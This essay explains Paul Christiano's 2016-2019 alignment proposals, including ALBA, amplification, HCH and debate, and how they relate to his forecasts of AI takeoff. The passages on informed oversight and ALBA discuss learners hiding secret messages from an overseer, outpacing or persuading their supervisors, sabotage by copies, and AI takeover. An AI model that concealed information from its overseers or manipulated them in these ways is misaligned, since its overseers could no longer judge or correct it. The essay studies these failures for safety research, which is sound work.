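# Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI takeoff and his iterated amplification proposals, 2016 to 2019

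## Two questions: how fast AI will change the world, and how to supervise AI that outstrips us

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Between 2016 and 2019, first as a doctoral student at Berkeley and then as a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, he published answers to two questions. The first was how quickly AI will go from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. People in the field call that period takeoff, and Christiano expected it to be gradual, at least by the field's standards. The second was how people can train and correct AI systems more capable than themselves. His main answer was iterated amplification, in which each trained system helps people supervise a stronger one. With Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, he also proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite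 sides before a weaker judge.

Christiano now thinks AI could accelerate very fast, so it has become pressing to know whether his methods needed his earlier forecast of gradual change. The two are easy to read as one package because he wrote both in the same few years, but that doesn't settle whether the methods needed the forecast.

### The takeoff dispute up to 2016

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself at explosive speed.

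Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. Spent interest adds up linearly, as y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. Reinvested interest compounds, so dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own thinking processes similarly reinvests its gains in its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either fizzle or explode, because a steady pace in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He added that a slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and suddenly have thousands of times as much hardware. One reader objected in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow growth.

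Hanson wanted to know what would let one small team get far ahead of everyone else. The scenario he doubted, which Muehlhauser (2016) quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, begins with a single AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. His favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early which computer tools would matter and built them to help him build better ones, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that no single team has those insights. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's case lacked strong recursion, in which a team's output quickly becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson still held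 his view in April 2016, when he told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) that some economic models contain quantities that could in theory drive each other into explosive growth but rarely do in practice.

Neither man could point to a case that resembled the one in dispute, in which an AI redesigns itself. No AI could do that in 2008, and Engelbart's tools had not redesigned the person who used them.

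Christiano expected a gradual takeoff. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking a single month. Christiano considered his own estimate relatively long among people who worry about alignment, but almost anyone else would consider it very short. His 2018 criterion for a slow takeoff also involves fast growth. It requires world output to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year.

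### Why supervision gets harder as AI gets better

In machine learning, a program makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The program gets better at whatever the score measures. If the score leaves out something the designer cares about, the procedure won't correct the omission. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, lists a wrong objective function as one source of AI accidents.

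For many tasks nobody can write down a good score, so a person has to judge the behaviour directly. Whoever supplies that judgement, human or machine, is the overseer. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) quoted Christiano as saying that an evaluator could spend several hours analysing a decision that the machine made in one second. This slows supervision but doesn't prevent it, because the overseer can choose which decisions to examine. Suppose a phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call, a situation it has never faced before. An evaluator can study that decision closely and skip the thousands of routine ones.

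The real barrier is that the supervisor may not understand the system's decisions. A weak chess player who grades a strong program's moves will mark down some of the best ones, and a program trained on those grades learns to play moves that look good to a weak player. The result of a chess game can expose the error, but a system that advises on economic policy or designs a drug may produce its results years later, in a form that nobody can trace to a particular decision. The same problem arises with the phone once its model of its owner's life is more accurate than the owner's own. Christiano pointed out that the owner might express annoyance at an interruption that was worth it, so asking "was that all right?" no longer gives a reliable answer.

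In Kumar's chess example, though, effort can make up for some lack of skill. An amateur who cannot follow a better player's move after a few minutes may follow it after a few hours of working through the alternatives. Christiano proposed having AI systems provide that effort. A less capable System 1 would do the grunt work of evaluating a more capable System 2, which would then help people train System 3. Human trainers would do less each round until eventually, he said, "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior."

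He worried about that end point too, comparing a complex intelligent machine to a large organisation whose work no individual can understand and which may come to pursue goals people would not like. The outcome then depends on whether each round preserves what the first human overseer wanted, and whether the capability gap, the difference in ability between a learner and its overseer, stays small enough for the overseer to judge the learner's work.

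In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why he thought failure here would be much worse than hiring a bad employee. He pictured ten bad employees for every human, some of them running the armed forces. By the time people noticed, the systems might control what people would need to hand the work to anyone else.

### The texts and their dates

The earliest of these ideas came out of a grant Christiano received as a student. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round, including $50,000 to Christiano for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gave September 2015 as the starting date for most projects. Christiano proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if asked. He meant this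 as a middle course between constant human control, which gets slower and more expensive as AI improves, and no oversight at all. One difficulty he named in advance was that operators would have to oversee work too complex for them to reason about unaided.

The grant funded his 2016 writing, which began in February with ALBA, his first full scheme for a chain of supervised learners. He had no position at OpenAI at the time. In June the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, reported that he had joined OpenAI as an intern and listed four new alignment posts by him (MIRI 2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from the same month, still gives his affiliation as Berkeley. He published "Capability amplification" and "Prosaic AI alignment" later that year.

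OpenAI's *Team update* names Christiano among several former interns who had returned full-time. He probably returned in January 2017, since MIRI (2017) already called him an OpenAI researcher in its February newsletter, and TIME also puts his arrival in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. He was therefore an OpenAI employee when the later texts appeared. These include his 2017 comparison of amplification with the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", "AI safety via debate" in May 2018, the amplification experiments of the same year, and "What failure looks like" in 2019.

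The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that many people now associate with Christiano, was founded after the 2016 to 2019 period covered here. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, and on 27 April he described ARC as new in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021).

Christiano published the core of his method two years before his full argument for gradual takeoff. This is only weak evidence that the method does not depend on the forecast, because he may well have expected gradual takeoff all along without writing up the argument.

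### Three kinds of continuity

People use "gradual" and "continuous" for at least three different claims about AI, and mixing up these claims causes much confusion about Christiano's work.

**Gradual progress in the world** is the claim that before each powerful AI system arrives, people will already be using slightly weaker ones and feeling their effects. On this view, by the time an AI can run a large company without help, companies will have spent a year or two using an AI that runs most of the business but needs a person to step in once a week. Managers will have learned how it behaves, competitors will have bought it, and regulators will have received complaints about it.

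A designer can choose **small training steps**, raising a learner's capability in increments small enough for the previous version to supervise the next. For example, a laboratory could take a chess program from beginner to grandmaster over one weekend, saving a copy every hour and using each copy to help grade its successor. Each step would be small, but people outside the laboratory would see a beginner on Friday and a grandmaster on Monday.

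**Continuity of method** means that engineers build powerful AI with techniques recognisably like today's. A company that trains a familiar kind of neural network with a hundred times more computing power has kept the method, whether the result is slightly better or much better.

Any of these kinds of continuity can occur without the others. The weekend chess program combines small training steps with a sudden change in the world. Computing got cheaper fairly steadily for decades while engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes and vacuum tubes with transistors, so progress was gradual even though the method was discontinuous. Evidence for one kind of continuity is therefore poor evidence for another. If a safety scheme needs small training steps, evidence about how fast the world economy will change does little to support or refute it.

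### Testing a design for dependence on gradual progress

The test is applied to each design choice separately and concerns only gradual progress in the world. The dependence is explicit if Christiano gave such progress as a reason for the choice. It is implicit if he did not, but the choice would fail or become pointless if a single laboratory built a system far ahead of anything else in use and nobody outside had experience with anything close. Otherwise, the choice does not depend on gradual progress.

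Three invented proposals show the difference. In the first, an engineer writes "we will try this out on weaker commercial systems first, because there will be plenty of them", which states the dependence on gradual progress outright. The second proposal is that companies repair each kind of fault after it causes a minor accident. It never mentions takeoff, but it also depends on gradual progress, because it works only if minor accidents come before catastrophic ones. The third would have every new version of a system pass a test set by the previous version. Whether that works does not depend on the state of the outside world.

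Verdicts of implicit dependence are the least certain, because they require judging what would happen in a situation the author did not discuss, and careful readers can disagree about that. The test also does not cover how Christiano came to his ideas. His expectations about takeoff may have led him to amplification, but a design can still work even if the belief that inspired it is wrong.

This matters largely because not everyone still expects a gradual takeoff, and Christiano's own recent forecasts are far more alarming. In September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the neural network design behind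 today's language models. His estimates were higher by November, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

Researchers still disagree about how fast AI will change the world. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029: around 20% from Ege Erdil and more than 50% from Daniel Kokotajlo. Cotra (2026) argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who agree AGI is close disagree about the danger because they have different views of how fast the physical world will change afterwards.

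A reader who has moved towards the faster forecasts has to decide how much of the 2016–2019 work to keep. Explicit dependence on a gradual takeoff is easier to deal with, because the reader can remove that reason and see whether Christiano's other reasons still support the choice, as they sometimes will. Implicit dependence is riskier, because a team could adopt the design for a rapid takeoff without any warning in the text that it wasn't built for one. A fast takeoff doesn't rule out choices with neither kind of dependence, though it may make them harder to carry out. An intelligence explosion inside one company could still consist of hundreds of small training steps, with the previous system checking each one, provided that the company takes the time to check.

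## ALBA, February 2016: a chain of learners, each trained by the one before

ALBA, which Christiano published in February 2016, is a scheme for training an AI through a sequence of supervised steps. It starts from a learning algorithm that somebody else has built, and the designer doesn't need to know how that algorithm works inside. The aim is a system that is about as useful as the one the algorithm would ordinarily produce, but that tries to do what its user wants. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) added that the safe system should be nearly as efficient as the ordinary one, and should remain so as the algorithms improve. Otherwise developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI would gain influence.

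### How the chain works

ALBA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores called rewards. After the first round, the overseer that sets the rewards is built partly from the previous learner.

The first overseer is a human, B⁰, who trains a learner called A¹. (The superscripts number the stages in the chain.) A¹ makes slightly worse decisions than the human whose scores it learned from, but far faster. If the human has, say, an hour to make a single decision, they can consult A¹ thousands of times. Christiano treats the human and A¹ together as one slow agent, B¹, which he hopes will decide better than either would alone. B¹ trains a new learner, A², and the human working with A² becomes B². At every stage, Bⁿ⁻¹ trains Aⁿ, and amplification (calling a fast, weak system many times to get a slower, stronger one) then turns Aⁿ into Bⁿ.

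Suppose a charity wants advice on how to spend a million dollars. A¹ can summarise a report or spot an obvious mistake in a budget, but it can't compare fifty aid programmes. A person with an hour and A¹'s help can get through hundreds of reports, check them for contradictions, and judge reliably whether a proposed plan is good. A² learns to write plans that pass this kind of inspection, and it writes them in seconds.

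A²'s reward for an action is a score from B¹, based on how good B¹ expects the consequences to be. Training pushes A² to get the best score for that action, without regard to later scores. In the discussion beneath Stuart Armstrong's critique *ALBA*, one commenter pointed out that all of a learner's planning ability must therefore come from its overseer. If B¹ can't foresee that a cheap contract will cause trouble in two years, training won't teach A² to avoid it.

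This makes some ordinary actions hard to score. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* gives the example of a robot that could store a photograph from its sensors for later use. The reward comes immediately, but the photograph may not matter until next month, so the overseer has to know in advance which information is worth keeping.

B¹ also takes thousands of times as much work as A¹ to reach one decision, so it can't score everything A² does. In ALBA the learner requests feedback only rarely and acts without a score the rest of the time. Christiano also wrote the scheme out as a program, *alba*, under the username paulfchristiano, with stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms that didn't exist yet. In one version the learner memorises what the overseer does and asks whenever it meets a new situation. He wrote that this version would actually work, "but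 good luck getting it to do anything". A learner that only memorises has to ask about nearly everything. To be useful, it would have to apply what it learned from one scored action to thousands of unscored ones.

In March 2017 Christiano gave an example of an extra cost he would be happy with. The overseer costs 1,000 times as much to run as the learner but judges only one action in 10,000, which adds 10% to the cost of training. The extra practice the learner needs adds another 10%, so the safe system costs 20% more than the unsafe one.

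### The two lemmas

To argue that the whole chain stays aligned, Christiano used the phrase "aligned at capacity c". He later explained that he meant an agent that tries to do what we want on every input and has competence c. The human counts as aligned from the start, because the aim is to do what that human wants. Two claims carry the property up the chain:

- **Bootstrapping Lemma:** if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then the amplified agent Bⁿ is aligned at a higher capacity, cⁿ⁺¹.
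- **Oversight Lemma:** if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then the learner Aⁿ that it trains is also aligned at capacity cⁿ.

Made-up numbers show how the lemmas fit together. Say the human has a capacity of 100 and the designer sets the first learner's capacity, c¹, at 90. The human is aligned and has enough capacity to judge a learner at 90, so by the Oversight Lemma A¹ is aligned at 90. The human then works with thousands of calls to A¹. If this adds 40 to A¹'s capacity, then by the Bootstrapping Lemma B¹ is aligned at 130.

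For the second round, the designer sets c² at 120, safely below 130. B¹ trains A², which is aligned at 120 by the Oversight Lemma. Amplification adds another 40, so B² is aligned at 160. A² is already better than the human who started the chain, although no agent has had to judge a learner more capable than itself.

The learners improve from round to round only if amplification adds more ability than training loses. Here amplification adds 40 each round and training loses 10, so each learner is 30 better than the one before. If amplification had added only 8, B¹ would have stood at 98 and A² at 88, and the learners would have got worse with every round. Later that year, in "Capability amplification", Christiano asked whether amplification can get past every level of ability.

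Although these claims are called lemmas, Christiano wrote in 2017 that he had formalised neither and that it might not be possible to formalise them completely. The single scale is a simplification, since one agent may be better at chemistry and another at reading people. He also warned users of *alba* that it had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely wouldn't be aligned if they ran it with powerful AI. Still, he gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing safe learners as good as the best unsafe ones.

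Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, was less hopeful in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. She thought ALBA depended on several claims that were merely plausible, including that amplification works and that overseers can judge what they see. She objected that people usually say "X is plausible" without a detailed model of why X would be true, which researchers need to prove anything or to know what to work on next. Her criticism seems fair when applied to the lemmas. They usefully break the problem into parts, but the parts are about as hard as the original problem.

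### The throttle

A learning algorithm won't necessarily stop improving at the level its overseer can handle. If someone finds an algorithm that can produce a superhuman strategist and runs it at full power under a human overseer, the Oversight Lemma no longer applies.

ALBA deals with this by assuming that the algorithm has a parameter c, which sets the learner's capability, and that performance rises continuously with c. The designer trains A¹ with c set to c¹, A² with c set to c², and so on, and can increase c as slowly as they like from one learner to the next. In practice c might be the size of a neural network, the length of training or the computing time allowed for each decision.

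This is an assumption about small training steps. Christiano didn't support it with a forecast about the world, and neither lemma has a premise about what other companies have built or how much of the economy runs on AI. So the dependence on gradual progress is implicit.

Two hypothetical cases test for implicit dependence. If one laboratory discovered an algorithm far ahead of everything else in use, the laboratory could still turn c down until the algorithm produced something a little weaker than a person, train A¹, and work upwards. The throttle would work even though the outside world was about to change abruptly. If AI instead transformed the economy over thirty years, with plenty of warning, but the best algorithm at the end of that time had only two settings, useless and superhuman, the throttle would fail despite the gradual progress. ALBA's throttle therefore has neither kind of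 dependence on gradual progress in the world.

This depends on learners improving smoothly as c increases. In the example above, B² has a capacity of 160. Suppose that learners improve smoothly up to 150, then jump to 300 at the next small increase in c. B² can train a learner at 150 but has no basis for judging one at 300, and no value of c produces a learner in between. The designer can stop at 150 or look for another way to weaken the learner, such as cutting its training short.

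A third option is to strengthen the overseer by stacking layers of amplification without training anything new. If each layer adds 40, getting from 160 past 300 takes four more layers. If each layer also calls the one below it 1,000 times, a single judgement takes a trillion times as much computation as one from B². That is why ALBA trains a fast learner after every amplification, and why a big jump in capability is so hard for it to handle.

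The designer also has to notice the jump. A learner that has overtaken its overseer may get excellent scores, as the chess program trained by a weak player would. The jump may also affect only one skill. A learner could stay at 150 on most tasks while becoming far better than B² at persuasion, the skill that would spoil B²'s judgement. So the designer needs some measure of ability other than the overseer's scores. OpenAI's later experiments, and other researchers' tests of oversight across capability gaps, give some evidence on how large a gap an overseer can tolerate.

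Small steps also add training time. In 2017 Christiano estimated how long it would take to train a whole series of learners. If each learner takes 20% as long to train as the next, training the whole series takes 25% longer than training the final learner alone, since 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25. But if the steps are very small, neighbouring learners are nearly alike and take similar times to train. If each took 90% as long as the next, a long series would take ten times as long to train as the final learner.

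Christiano's suggestions for saving that work included starting each learner from the previous one's state, or merging the series into a single agent that helps to set its own reward as it trains. He thought the merged version was more practical, but warned that it makes throttling, the safeguard the argument relies on, much harder, because the designer can no longer increase the capacity of separate learners one at a time.

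Developers in a hurry will be tempted to take bigger steps. A fast takeoff may not make this worse, because a laboratory years ahead of everyone else has time to go slowly, while companies in a close race during a gradual takeoff may not feel that they do.

ALBA does rely on continuity of method, which is outside the designer's control. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor objected that the scheme covers only systems that get their abilities from learning, not from search or logic. She argued that a learner can get usable feedback on object recognition but mostly not on philosophy. Christiano replied that powerful AI could consist of learning alone, which he thought was the most likely single possibility, though not especially likely. He added that ALBA could incorporate search in a straightforward way. Another participant couldn't see how and asked him to write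 it up.

### What the overseer can miss

Keeping the learner less capable than its overseer may not be enough, because a weaker agent can still think of something its overseer has missed. Christiano recognised this problem, which came to be known as informed oversight.

Taylor (2016, writing as jessicat) formalized this in *Informed oversight*. A strong agent B wants a weaker agent A to choose an action y that is good according to some standard U. B can't observe U(y) directly, so it rewards A with its own estimate, B(y). This works if A can't predict where B's estimate is wrong, because A then earns the most reward by choosing good actions. But A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B didn't have, and these could help it predict B's errors.

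One of Taylor's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A solves it and hands in only some of the squares. B is the better solver and can find solutions of its own, but most don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether those squares belong to a complete solution. A could easily fix this by handing in the whole grid. An example involving pictures of cats is harder to fix. B wants pictures with no secret message hidden in the pixels, but it can't detect such messages. It must therefore give clean and tampered pictures the same score, so A has no incentive to leave the messages out.

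Christiano's example was plagiarism. An artist needs to see only one painting to copy it, but a critic who wants to be sure a painting is original has to compare it with every other painting, and more intelligence helps the critic only a little.

The obvious response is to let the overseer see how the learner arrived at its action. If the learner looked up a particular painting, the critic only has to check that one. Taylor pointed out that B would then have to understand something about A's internal structure. That is hard to reconcile with ALBA, which is supposed to work with any learning algorithm, even one that nobody understands. Christiano also considered training the learner to explain itself, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score, so the goal of earning approval can conflict with the goal of giving useful information.

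MIRI made the problem one of eight research topics in Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI's version of the problem is how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

Narrowing the gap between learner and overseer doesn't solve this. It leaves the learner with fewer ideas that are beyond its overseer, but the Sudoku problem arises even when B is clearly the better solver. For the Oversight Lemma to hold, the overseer needs to know what the learner knows about the action in question, and a higher average ability doesn't guarantee that. This requirement is the same however fast AI progresses outside the laboratory.

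### How rare errors grow

Amplification can make rare errors common, even if every overseer judges well nearly all the time. Suppose A¹ goes badly wrong on one question in a million, and B¹ asks it 1,000 questions for each decision. If a single bad answer can spoil the result, B¹ goes wrong about once in 1,000 decisions. If A² then learns to copy B¹ faithfully, including its mistakes, and B² asks A² 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one answer is bad is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

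The damage is smaller if the learner pursues reward instead of copying. An overseer that fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a learner that maximises the average will still avoid actions that the overseer nearly always marks as terrible. Imperfect training could still leave some errors, which amplification would then multiply.

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy in which three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, two or more fail together about 0.03% of the time. This step makes the agent more reliable but somewhat less capable, and amplification does the reverse. The designer alternates the two, hoping that both reliability and capability rise overall.

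The vote can fail in several ways. Identical copies will share a blind spot and fail on the same question, so the designer has to find copies that differ. Voting is also harder for agents than for backup computers, because a calculation has one right answer that all the working machines will agree on. Three sensible advisers may propose three different plans, and then they need to recognise which of the others' plans are sound. A failing agent that is much cleverer than the other two could persuade them to accept something harmful. Christiano thought that if no such remedy worked well, cascading failures could make the whole approach unworkable.

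The errors also complicate the advice to raise c slowly. Smaller steps keep each learner closer to its overseer, but they require more rounds, and errors can multiply in each one. A designer could offset this by using fewer calls per round. Two rounds of 30 calls multiply a small error rate by about 900, which is no worse than one round of 1,000 calls.

### Armstrong's objection

The lemmas assume that an agent can stay aligned while its capacity grows. Armstrong argued that this assumption makes little sense, because whether an agent is aligned depends on what it can do.

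Armstrong's example starts with a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. The human trains A¹ to follow an approximation of r, B¹ trains A² to follow a better one, and so on. If the humans never look for stranger cases, the chain can at best get closer and closer to r. Eventually some learner Aⁿ becomes powerful enough to take over, and its overseer fully agrees to this because they share an objective. Aⁿ then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody considered when they approved r and keeps maximising r there, probably with disastrous results.

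No agent in this story changed its goals. Because r was never right outside ordinary life, the chain was in one sense misaligned from A¹, or even from the original human. In another sense it became misaligned only at Aⁿ, because the early agents were too weak for the error to matter.

Christiano conceded that his abstractions were a likely place for the approach to fail. But he thought the objection failed if "aligned at capacity c" meant "trying its best to do what we want". If people can see that maximising r would harm them, for example by taking away their control of the situation, then an overseer that trains its successor to maximise r isn't trying its best to do what they want. He added that he had meant alignment on every input, not only everyday ones.

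Armstrong replied that somebody still has to establish what people really want in exotic circumstances, when people are so easy to manipulate. Christiano didn't think an agent needed to know that. He said he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in mundane situations but could still try to help him get it, and that trying would be enough to avert catastrophe. Another commenter doubted that people would notice the conflict in time, and thought the reward function would usually harm human interests in ways nobody sees until the effects arrive.

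Christiano and Armstrong came closest to agreement when Christiano remarked that a trained system may behave catastrophically in situations it has never seen. Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano wanted to treat this risk as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could work on separately from how to set the reward. Armstrong disagreed, saying that if nothing was wrong with the reward function, ALBA was needlessly complicated. He expected ALBA to be more useful in practice, as a way of extending human preferences to unusual cases, than in theory.

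A reader of the LessWrong copy of *ALBA* distinguished two meanings of "aligned" that the dispute tends to blur. An agent that shares people's underlying values stays aligned as its capacity grows. An agent that behaves well only in the cases its designers envisaged may not. Christiano's definition requires something like the first, stronger meaning. Armstrong has shown that a designer would have little evidence that an agent meets this definition, but he hasn't shown that the idea is incoherent. The early learners are tested in ordinary circumstances, where good behaviour is equally consistent with both meanings.

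Small training steps don't prevent this failure, since Armstrong's chain fails even though every step is small. Gradual AI progress in the world might help, because people would see slightly weaker agents make slightly strange choices and could correct r before any agent was strong enough to take over. Christiano's reply was instead about what each agent is trying to do, and it would apply equally if one laboratory ran the whole chain over a weekend.

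## Capability amplification, 2016, and the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, 2017

ALBA works only if each round of amplification adds ability. In October 2016 Christiano separated this requirement from the rest of the scheme and called it the problem of capability amplification. He wanted to know whether repeated rounds could reach any level of ability or would stop improving at some point.

### Improving a policy without defining a good one

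A policy maps each situation an agent meets to what the agent does. To train a good policy directly, a designer has to define "good", and Christiano thought the obvious definitions all failed. A system that imitates people is no better than they are, and one that does whatever looks good to people is limited by their judgement. Simple goals such as keeping a bridge standing leave out most of what people care about. People do care about consequences over decades, but those arrive too late to be used for training.

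Christiano instead proposed specifying a procedure that turns a policy A into a better policy, A⁺. The procedure can call A many times, set up copies of A that talk to one another, and involve a person using any other tools they have. In his example, A runs in one second and the procedure can take a day, so A⁺ is better than A but far slower.

His worked example gives the person only twenty seconds. The question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and A alone answers "I don't know." The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. A had the facts but couldn't split the question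 up and combine the answers. A learner trained on many exchanges like this one could learn to give the final answer immediately.

Christiano thought this should be easier than building a good agent from scratch, because the designer already has a slightly weaker policy and can accept a very slow result. He still couldn't rule out that it was the whole alignment problem restated. He also considered it less tractable than his other research problems, and recommended it to philosophically minded researchers rather than machine learning specialists. When he later republished the post, this advice surprised a reader who had gathered from the surrounding posts that amplification was a promising direction.

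### Reachability and obstructions

A⁺ is too slow for everyday use, so it is used to train something faster. Christiano therefore considered a class of policies that a designer can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C in this class is reachable from A if people would be at least as happy with A⁺ as with C in any situation likely to arise. C is also reachable if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from the trivial policy, which does nothing.

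An obstruction divides the class into a lower and an upper part, such that amplifying a policy from the lower part never yields one as good as any policy in the upper part. Christiano wanted researchers to look for amplification methods and obstructions together. If they found a method that reaches every policy below some line, and an obstruction at the same line, they would know exactly how far amplification can go.

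Christiano gave an artificial example of an obstruction. Imagine a person whose brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every string of zeros and ones, and who must hear the string at one digit per second before answering. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can ask about a string longer than N digits. Splitting the string doesn't help, because the answers are random and those for the parts give no information about the answer for the whole. Amplifying a policy that relies only on strings of up to N digits therefore never produces one that relies on longer strings.

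How much this matters depends on what the inaccessible answers contain. If they are random noise, nothing is lost. If they contain subtle facts about human values, Christiano thought an agent could manage without them for a while. It would still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control, and keep their agent from falling behind its competitors, and it could learn the rest later. He was more worried about information that helps an agent act effectively, such as a way to make accurate predictions, because a rival with that information might outcompete the amplified system.

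One reader pointed out a weakness in the definition of reachability. A chain of policies can include one that is worse than the amplified version of the policy before it, and this worse policy may amplify better. A policy can therefore count as reachable even though nobody has a way to find the chain that leads to it.

### HCH, the limit of repeated amplification

Amplifying the trivial policy once gives a person working unaided for the allotted time. The second amplification gives a person who can consult many such people, and the third gives a person who can consult people who can themselves consult others. Christiano argued that, under some simple mathematical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed limit. Further rounds of training cannot take the scheme beyond what this limit can do.

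The limit closely resembles HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano had defined HCH in January 2016 in a post he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In that post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

If every copy passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. In one commenter's example of how the process could finish, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could prove it from three smaller results, so he gives each of them to a different copy. Those copies keep dividing the work until they reach problems they can solve directly, then pass the answers back up. Another commenter worried that the definition also permits strange solutions, such as an answer that brainwashes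 whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition can allow several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

Nobody can build HCH itself, but a designer can train an approximation. One version uses an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. This version can't be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. He thought a version based on reinforcement learning could probably match its underlying algorithm.

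HCH also lets researchers study amplification without any AI. If no arrangement of people, each working for a limited time, can do a task, then amplification built on those people can't either. Christiano's hard case was to write a very good textbook on general relativity using people who work for one day each and have never encountered calculus. It might be that none of them could understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across the group, which would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

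A reader later asked Christiano what a tree of people ten levels deep could do if each person had a day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to material held elsewhere, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would be doing, but nobody answered. It was the right question, because adding people doesn't give any one person more time, and Christiano hadn't included a worked example with his guess.

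### The universality threshold

Some groups surely get stuck. A billion five-year-olds with a day each probably couldn't write the relativity textbook under any set of rules simple enough for them to follow. Christiano calls a reasoner universal if enough copies of it, suitably organised, can become arbitrarily smart. He thinks chimpanzees fall below the threshold for universality and most people above some level of intelligence are past it.

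Such a threshold is a discontinuity, but it need not produce a jump in any single round. Suppose the threshold is at 100 on an invented scale, and each round of amplification and training increases a system's distance from it by a tenth. A system that starts at 101 reaches 101.1 after one round and about 217 after fifty. One that starts at 99 falls to 98.9 after one round and to zero before the fiftieth. The two systems look almost the same for the first few rounds. An overseer could keep up with every step of the successful chain, but a few good early rounds would not prove that a chain will keep improving.

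Starting from a human is meant to put the chain above the threshold from the beginning. In Christiano's formal version, every round of amplification uses both a person and the current policy, so even if the first learner is useless, the two together can still do whatever the person could do alone. The designer doesn't have to wait for a machine to become universal, or for anyone else to build a system close to that level, so the threshold doesn't make the method depend on gradual progress in the world. Christiano uses the same idea of a threshold in his 2018 argument about takeoff.

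The scheme may not be able to use everything a person can do. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considered a clever argument that persuades one copy of him to sabotage the group's work. Showing the argument to ten copies doesn't help, since it will persuade all ten. He proposed breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. But people can't always break down what they know how to do. Someone who speaks French may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, and will do worse if they never see the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

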